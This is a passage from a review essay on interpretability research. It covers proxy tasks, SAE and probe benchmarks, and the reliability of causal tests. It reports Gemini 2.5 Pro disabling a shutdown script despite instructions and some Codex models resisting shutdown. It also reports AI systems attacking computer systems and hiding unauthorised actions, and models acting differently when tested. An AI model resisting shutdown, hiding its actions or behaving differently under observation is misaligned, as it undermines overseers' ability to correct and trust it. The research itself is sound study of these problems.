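The DeepMind argument starts from a practical aim. Nanda and colleagues want a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They want research to produce useful results within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. Someone who expects AGI much later would feel less urgency, but Nanda and colleagues think frequent feedback speeds up research on any timescale.

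Nanda and colleagues believe that complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, and larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate and hide what it did. Modern models are even harder to explain because they write long chains of reasoning and use tools, and an explanation of a single token covers very little of that. Models designed to be readable might avoid some of these problems, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such models will become efficient enough to use at the frontier.

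They also think partial understanding is often enough. In their picture, some legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics also affects its performance. The field's successes, such as finding the planned rhymes in Claude's poems, came from studying the legible structure. They are content to leave much of the tail unexplained, or at most to put limits on what it can do.

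The last step is measuring progress. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The team improved that score. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. Nanda and colleagues feel that they learned little about the value of SAEs in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and far more once they tried to put SAEs to use.

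From this they conclude that ambitious and modest methods should face the same test, which is whether they help with a task that matters.

### Proxy tasks

Most of the tasks that matter to them involve future models, which nobody can study yet. So they recommend choosing a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task on today's models that tracks progress toward it. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

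Another project they supervised set out to control what a model learns when nobody can clean its training data. The proxy task was to keep a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every fine-tuning example, without changing the data. Removing the unwanted concepts from the activations during training worked, but blocking gradients along those concepts' directions did not.

A proxy task can also test understanding. For instance, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, which anyone can test. Nanda and colleagues prefer such predictions about behaviour to statements like "this feature is causally meaningful", which are hard to check without accepting the method that produced them. Researchers studying hallucination came across SAE features that seemed to respond to people and things the model knew facts about.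 Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar names or say "I don't know" to easy questions. This effect is more convincing because the researchers had not used refusals to answer when they searched for the features.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach, but the team tries to look for a proxy task after about two weeks and to drop the project if it finds none. Lindsey is warier of such tasks, and his team explores freely and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. In one project, the team started with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two exploring before finding a direction that seemed to represent the model's assistant persona. The researchers asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules). Nanda and colleagues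 accept that the project might have failed if Lindsey's team had tried to think of proxy tasks from the start. They attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which usually contain something interesting to find.

### Starting with the simplest method

Once researchers have a task, Nanda and colleagues advise them to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. They illustrate this with a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. When the model learned that it would shut down before finishing them all, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

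Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it resisted shutdown out of confusion rather than a drive for self-preservation, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They ended their investigation there, without examining any activations. The explanation may not apply to every model, since Palisade Research, a safety group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

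The sentences in a model's written reasoning can also serve as the units of an explanation. Google DeepMind's companion post describes "thought anchors", an approach that treats each sentence as a step that depends on earlier ones. To measure a sentence's importance, researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If 40 of the first set and 75 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence raised the chance of success by 35 percentage points. The method doesn't identify the neurons or features involved, but it covers a span of reasoning that would take thousands of separate runs of the network to trace.

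In the companion post, the team also says its interpretability tools are good at producing qualitative findings, including unexpected ones, but poor at giving complete or precise results. The team would use them to work out whether a model was scheming or confused after it did something alarming, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, but not to show that a model is safe in general.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

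A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly been trying to understand networks fully by decomposing them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable.

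Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced it, and a list of ten thousand components would not answer that directly.

The team also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one of the DeepMind team's favourite simple methods, reading the model's reasoning, which was enough in the shutdown case because Gemini had written down what confused it.

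Lindsey says the Anthropic team now describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction. Its recent projects include work on NLAs, on the "workspace" of concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, and on how representations of emotions affect behaviour. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their tools by testing them on the tasks they are meant for. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that their J++ lens finds the unspoken intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or another recent variant.

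Anthropic is also beginning to base production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, though the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right, because NLAs often invent details. The case for moving away from full decomposition therefore rests more on what the tools have already found than on any guarantee that they will catch the next problem.

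### How the methods compare on set tasks

Several direct comparisons from 2025 support the pragmatic argument. Elaborate abstractions did worse than simple ones, at least when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

The DeepMind team's *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared a classifier built on a few SAE features with a linear probe on the raw activations. Both were trained to detect harmful intent in a user's message and tested on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data as well as on familiar ones. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar attacks. The SAE classifier fitted its training data but generalised distinctly worse, although the researchers had expected it to generalise better because readable features ought to capture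 the concept and ignore accidental patterns. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with other probes on 113 datasets, including under conditions where SAEs should help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods did not consistently improve results. Nanda and colleagues mention one later exception, in which SAEs seemed to make better detectors of personal information, but even there they did worse when the data was only in English.

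*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. In the detection test, each method scored texts on how strongly they contained a concept. Each method's result is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

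The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include a given concept in its answer. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, but one with marks of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. This stops a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept at the expense of fluency or the instruction.

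| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning a single direction | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

SAEs did badly at both detecting concepts and steering the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but was worse than the SAEs at steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept won't necessarily make the model express it, which is a good reason to choose a method for each task rather than expect one method to be best at both.

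The same distinction explains part of the SAEs' low steering score in *AxBench*, which depends partly on how people chose and labelled features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that the features that respond most to a concept in the input are rarely those that most affect the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's two features for "green", only one of which could change the answer about grass, are another example of this mismatch.

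Success at detecting and steering concepts is weak evidence that a method can find a mechanism. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), tests that ability directly with four tasks and five models. The tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark scores the resulting circuits at many sizes so that the results don't depend on a favorable choice of size. Methods that estimate importance from gradients and methods that learn which components to switch off did best.

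The other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable of a high-level algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a list. It scores methods by interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search, which trains on these interventions, scored highest. SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector.

Later work has changed how one should read these rankings. Distributed alignment search has an advantage in such tests because researchers specify in advance which variable it should find. The raw entries that matched SAE features were also not MLP neurons, and MLP neurons may be better units. For circuits, the ranking can also depend on the attribution rule, as it did when Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons.

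Newer tools have also done well at tasks where nobody names the concept in advance. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents audit the reward-exploiting model, the agents did better with NLAs than with the baseline tools, although NLAs gave no advantage in predicting responses to edited prompts. Nanda similarly considers SAEs quite good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is already known.

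### The case for full understanding

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that a task can only reward researchers for finding what someone thought to include in it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), refers to an early paper on transformer circuits in which Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain known safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models that did not yet exist. A probe for deception can't reveal new problems, because someone must already have thought of deception and collected examples of it.

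Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the choice to two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time, but each gives only a little information and may suggest the wrong explanation. With a debugger, the programmer can see everything the program is doing and discover several false assumptions at once. If a model were scheming, its behaviour might fit several explanations equally well, and only seeing the mechanism could show which was right.

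Gao also argues that if we don't know why a safety method works, we can't tell when it will stop working on future models. For example, a vector that suppresses test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 might fail on its successor without warning. Someone who understood how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests would have a better chance of noticing that its successor did it differently.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind approach, warns that proxy tasks may drift away from the goal because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open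 problems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, claiming that researchers who pursue both understanding and task scores will end up pursuing only the scores. It cites NLAs as failing by both standards, because they can invent what they report and cannot show which part of an activation led to it.

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind agree that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and that part of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They think the next researcher to join would do more good on a practical problem, because curiosity already draws so many people to basic science. They also deny that tasks must reward only what people already know. In one of their favourite examples, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other teams to discover it.

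That example is weaker than it sounds. Nanda and colleagues admit in a footnote that the teams also received a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant the goal, so part of the challenge amounted to a clever text search. The test's designers also knew what there was to find. Nobody knows that about a model in real use, so an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is harmless or the tool has missed something.

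But the ambitious side can't yet offer a debugger for a large model either. Its best circuits come from small or specially trained networks, and the most complete decomposition of an ordinary language model covers one smaller than GPT-2 small and loses much of that model's ability. The pragmatists hardly dispute that full understanding would be as valuable as Gao's comparison suggests, but they doubt that anyone will achieve it in time.

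### What would change their minds

Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method, including one from ambitious reverse-engineering, if it clearly beat simple ones on an important proxy task. So far they have seen little of this, but their main evidence dates from 2025. Cammarata now argues that the outlook for understanding whole networks is much better than he had feared, and reports finding similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. To persuade the pragmatists, he or others would have to use those neurons to solve a problem that a probe or a careful prompt could not. In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

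Gao argues that researchers doing ambitious work can get feedback from the work itself by checking whether circuits are getting smaller and easier to follow while still passing strict ablation tests. If that progress stalled as models grew, it would be evidence against his programme. The pragmatists wouldn't accept success on this measure as proof of usefulness, because the same kind of internal score misled them about SAEs.

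testingthewaters proposes a test closer to what both sides want: an explanation should predict a model's behaviour in new situations better than simply reading the prompt does. The post suggests trying Goodfire's accounts of neurons on material unlike ordinary text, including gibberish, jailbreaks, the rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation that failed there would be of little help in anticipating unfamiliar problems, however well it described familiar ones.

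The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse model comes close to passing such a test, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake on long nested lists before they had seen one. The ambitious side needs a result like this for a much larger model and a more serious failure. The pragmatists would still ask whether someone without the circuit could have found the mistake just as quickly by trying a few long lists.

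## Does passing a causal test show that an explanation is right?

Pragmatists and their critics both rely on causal tests. But an explanation's score depends partly on how researchers run the test, and explanations that contradict one another can all pass.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make when they ablate part of a model, such as which parts to remove and what to put in their place. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared had made the same choices.

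An invented example shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose the logit difference on one prompt is 4. A circuit contributes 1, and a single head outside it contributes 3. On the only other prompt in the dataset, the head contributes 1, so its average contribution is 2. We ablate the head and record how much of the original 4 is left.

| What replaces the head's output | Logit difference | Circuit's score |
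|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 + 0 = 1 | 25% |
| Its value on the other prompt (resample ablation) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 50% |
| Its average (mean ablation) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 75% |

The circuit is the same in every row. Zero ablation removes everything the head does, while mean ablation keeps whatever the head does on a typical prompt, which is then counted as part of the circuit's performance.

Scores for real circuits vary at least as much. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit for the Mary and John sentence at 87 per cent, using mean ablation on whole heads at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resample ablation, and even lower scores when they ablated every token position. When they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. This is worrying because the connection-level test best fits the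 claim by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of connections.

The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, the circuit recovers 4.5 / 5 = 90 per cent of the total. But its scores on the separate prompts are 75 and 150 per cent, which average 112.5 per cent. Averaging the separate percentages also gave a much higher figure for the real circuit, which scored tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. An average near 100 per cent can therefore come from a circuit whose logit differences are far too small on some prompts and far too large on others.

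Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The transformer computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can omit the connection. An earlier study had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues scored them against the resample-ablation circuit, which matched the ablation the methods used, and all three could recover it perfectly.

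So researchers have to decide what they want to explain. They can use zero ablation to study why GPT-2 produces a name at all, or take that for granted and use mean ablation to study how it picks the name.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit score shows whether the chosen parts are enough to produce a behaviour, but it does not test explanations of what those parts do. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. As Miller and colleagues describe it, researchers replace activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

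Suppose a network outputs whether a + b is odd or even. The proposed explanation is that one unit records whether a is even, another records whether b is even, and the output depends on whether the two match. The network outputs "odd" on the input (4, 7). To test the explanation, we replace the first unit's activation with its value on (10, 3), since 10 is also even, and the second unit's with its value on (6, 9), since 9 is also odd. We replace everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the output should still be "odd". If the first unit instead records whether a is greater than 5, the replacement changes what it records, and the output may change too.

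The full method also separates every path from input to output, so that a unit can receive a different replacement on each path. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, and a signal can go through or around each one. That makes 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) paths, before counting separate heads and token positions. Miller and colleagues left out experiments that treat paths separately because such experiments are often intractable.

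A vague explanation can pass even this test. If it states only that a unit depends on the whole input, the test can replace the unit's value only with its value on the same input, which changes nothing. A good result is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation allows many replacements.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether a fixed test picks out a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways. One way is to check that input a or input b is true and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check separately for "a without b" and "b without a".

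They first listed the network's circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two XOR algorithms and searching the network for places that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

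One neuron can have several interpretations. If a and b are each 0 or 1 and a neuron's activation is a + b, the activation can be 0, 1 or 2. We would call the neuron an OR gate if we counted anything above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

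These counts probably don't carry over to language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases where rival explanations could give different results. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. The circuit test was also easy to pass, since a circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone. Many circuits that pass it would fail under the adversarial masks that Bushnaq and colleagues used on "The princess lost". Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem.

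### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to translate activations into an algorithm's variables, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

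- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because such a map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and put each in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map produces an activation that makes the rest of the network output the answer the algorithm requires. The network's outputs then match the algorithm's perfectly, even though it is the map that implements the algorithm, not the network.

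Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. They repeated the four-object matching experiment from the original work on distributed alignment search. When they used rotations, the match for the main algorithm became much worse in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that that layer no longer held the variables in a simple form. When they used flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. One of these maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent even on an untrained network.

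They also tested open Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came back in the same order or in reverse. When the weights were random, non-linear maps gave perfect scores on models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they don't solve the task, so this result comes from the experiment alone. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained version of the largest model, and their score rose roughly as that model's ability improved.

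Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations are the right choice, but they cannot justify it formally. Researchers may miss information that a model stores non-linearly if they allow only rotations, but they will find whatever they look for if they allow any transformation.

### Swaps through the wrong pathway

Even a rotation can find a variable that isn't there, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 as an "interpretability illusion". Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 for some inputs and 1 for others, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every normal input, although changing it would affect later layers. Neither coordinate therefore affects the model's normal choice between these inputs.

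Now we swap the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the two coordinates. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). The part of their difference, (2, 0), that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the base becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has moved. The swap has joined an idle signal in the first coordinate to a dormant pathway through the second, which makes it look as if the diagonal direction holds a variable that the model uses.

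Makelov and colleagues considered such explanations unfaithful because they use a part of the activation that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues, who had developed Boundless DAS, replied in 2024 that a real variable may also lie partly in such a region, so using that region does not by itself prove that an explanation is an illusion. They added that the explanation was still useful for predicting and controlling the model.

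Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) revived the dispute in *Parasite Features* with cases in which the pathway is not dormant. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. In their main example, they looked for an alignment with a deliberately absurd rule that no competent model follows. The rule makes the verb depend on the subject's gender instead of its number, so "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

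They used maps slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotate the activation and then apply a reversible linear map to two of its coordinates. For a one-dimensional variable, a swap with a linear map has the form

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, r is the direction the swap reads from, and w is the direction it writes to. With a rotation, r and w are the same. With other linear maps they can differ, so a swap can read gender and write verb number.

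Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers output "are" if the second coordinate is above 0. Both sentences have singular subjects, so their activations are (−1, −2) and (1, −2). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), swapping from "woman" into "man" gives (−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 2), and the model writes "are". A rotation could raise the second coordinate by at most 1, to −1, which would leave the verb singular. Rotations are safer, but they would still fail if the two groups were further apart or closer to the boundary at 0.

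In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the more flexible maps made gender control the verb on sentences outside their training data. Rotations had a weaker effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the two groups of inputs, another direction steers the output, and each group is compact enough that swaps within it don't cross the boundary. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

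A second case is more plausible than the rule about gender. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4 and carries a one. A published benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models also use a carry variable. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map found one in layer 20 that passed the test.

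Three further results suggest that it was a parasite:

- The same method could make the presence of a carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No sensible way of adding would do this.
- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is slightly more than removing two random dimensions did, but far too little for a variable that addition depends on, unless other parts of the model made up for the loss.
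- The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, the two lined up.

Llama may still represent the carry in some non-linear form. The experiment shows only that a successful swap was poor evidence for it.

### What formal verification can prove

The tests so far use samples of inputs, so an explanation that passes may still fail on other inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove bounds on how large the error of SAEs and transcoders can be over whole regions of inputs.

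Ladner and Althoff's main proposition applies to one layer at a time. A researcher sets a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the vector that enters an MLP, which defines a box of possible inputs. An algorithm then tries to prove that, everywhere in the box, each entry of the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's by at most a chosen amount, δ. If it succeeds, the result holds for every point in the box, provided that the underlying verification software is sound. The proof assistant Lean has checked the steps they added.

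If the algorithm fails to confirm a limit on the error, the error may still be within that limit. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases, and practical verifiers save time by overestimating the error. For example, if the worst error in a box is 0.8, the algorithm might confirm a limit of 1.2 but not one of 1.0.

The proposition does not cover the whole computation from prompt to answer. Covering it would require showing that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff have not managed this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they used was about five times too small.

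They also report that attacks limited to replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the 20 strongest SAE features before and after to 0.27 in GPT-2's worst layer, which corresponds to sharing eight or nine of the 20. In some cases the change in features may have been appropriate, since GPT-2's predicted next token also changed for 21 per cent of these small paraphrases. In their most striking example, features about biology disappear from a sentence about culturing a sample. However, they found the activation that shows this by searching the space between the activations of real paraphrases, so it may not correspond to any sentence.

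Training an SAE to keep the provable error small reduced the limit by about 90 per cent at layer 6. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

A guarantee of this kind rules out a replacement that fails on slightly different inputs. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits, because two different procedures can give the same outputs over the whole box.

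### Restrictions and controls

The simplest reply to the theorem about unrestricted maps is to restrict them, for example to rotations. A rotation can't act as an arbitrary lookup table, and it makes parasite features harder to find. But restricting maps to rotations doesn't rule out parasite features, or the many alignments that Méloux and colleagues found using whole neurons and no learned map.

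Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained non-linear maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. But parasite features pass this kind of test, because both of their directions are real and only the link between them is false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues made a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. Although the test sentences used none of the training nouns or adjectives, a swap still raised the probability of the intended judgement relative to the other one by a factor of 37.

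Comparing the result with one from a random network shows how much of the score the method can produce by itself. Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca, and the alignments to the random version failed further checks. The comparison is useful for other methods too. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 study in which features from SAEs trained on random networks got automatic interpretability scores similar to those for features from trained networks. But the comparison can miss a parasite, which may fail on a random network and still be false, because it needs a steering direction that training may have created.

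A better control for parasites is to run the same search on the same model for a rule that it cannot be using. If the search also finds such a rule, for example that gender controls verbs or that a carry adds 7, then finding a sensible rule is little evidence that the model uses it. Researchers can also remove the supposed variable and check whether the behaviour gets worse, although other components may compensate.

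### A margin of error for the score

Researchers often run a few thousand interventions and report one number, without indicating how much it might change in another sample. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) requires them to first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The score is then an average over that population, and standard statistics can put limits on it.

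If n tests each give a result between 0 and 1, their average is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose 870 of 1,000 swaps succeed. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.04, so the true accuracy is between about 0.83 and 0.91. A margin of 0.01 would take more than 18,000 swaps.

This formula holds only if researchers fix n in advance. Many check the results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes them more likely to report a score that is high by chance. Asiaee therefore uses wider limits that hold simultaneously at every point in the experiment. With a version of these limits that adapts to how much the results vary, certifying a claim took 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

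The method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without biasing the score. If one kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated population but half of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and every other result gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported in tests on circuits in GPT-2 small and on simplified versions of image networks. The results also depended on the choice of interventions. Asiaee's approach addresses chance and undeclared choices, including some that Miller and colleagues criticised. But it can't distinguish a real variable from a parasite, and a parasite that passes 97 per cent of swaps would get a narrow margin around 0.97.

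### When two explanations count as the same

Some explanations that pass a test may differ only in how they are written. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers compare two models without first describing what either does.

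The procedure makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. If the two models work in the same way, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time, giving a score near 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

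Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits.

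If this works more widely, researchers could study a small model and check whether the result applies to a larger one. The procedure also partly answers the non-uniqueness objection, because it gives a reason to treat some rival explanations as one. But for trained models, it needs a circuit before it can make variants. If many circuits pass the usual tests, the result may depend on which one the researcher starts with. A high score also shows only that two models work alike, so any explanation of them could still be wrong.

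### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider whether interpretability needs a single right explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. On this view, an explanation of a network only has to let people predict or control it. Wu and colleagues defended their method on the same grounds, and the pragmatists judge theirs that way too.

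This answers the non-uniqueness objection well when the rival explanations agree about everything their users care about. It is a weaker defence of parasite features. For example, someone can use the supposed carry variable to change Llama's answer from 91 to 81, but the variable does not correctly explain how Llama reached 91.

Safety researchers often need an explanation to hold in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose one explanation of a model's refusals is that it recognises harmful requests, and another is that it recognises safety tests. Both may fit every result in the laboratory and let engineers strengthen or weaken refusals there, but they predict different responses to a harmful request from a real user. An auditor can't accept both and has to find an input that distinguishes them, as (4, 6, 8) did for the three ways of adding three numbers.

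## Fine detail against coverage: what is left unexplained

An explanation can pass every causal test and still explain very little of what a model does. To cover more, researchers usually have to accept coarser units or larger errors. How much detail or accuracy they lose depends partly on what they are trying to cover.

### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage of the computation is the share of the model's work that an explanation reproduces for a given answer. Coverage of inputs is the share of texts for which the explanation holds. Coverage of behaviours is the share of what a model can do, such as adding, rhyming or refusing, that anyone has explained at all.

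An abstraction can explain much of a model's computation but cover few prompts or behaviours, or the reverse. An attribution graph may trace most of the influences behind an answer, but it covers a single prompt. The test-awareness vector that Anthropic's researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on many prompts, but it concerned one behaviour and explained almost none of the computation behind it. A natural language autoencoder can describe activations on any text, whatever the model is doing, but it doesn't show how the model computes anything.

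Coverage of the computation can be measured in different ways, and two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer. They measured how accurately each method reproduced the MLP layers' outputs and how well it preserved the model's predictions. The neurons at first did badly on both, and reproduced the outputs less accurately than always guessing the average would. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained linear correction, after which the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did but still reproduced the outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little to the predictions.

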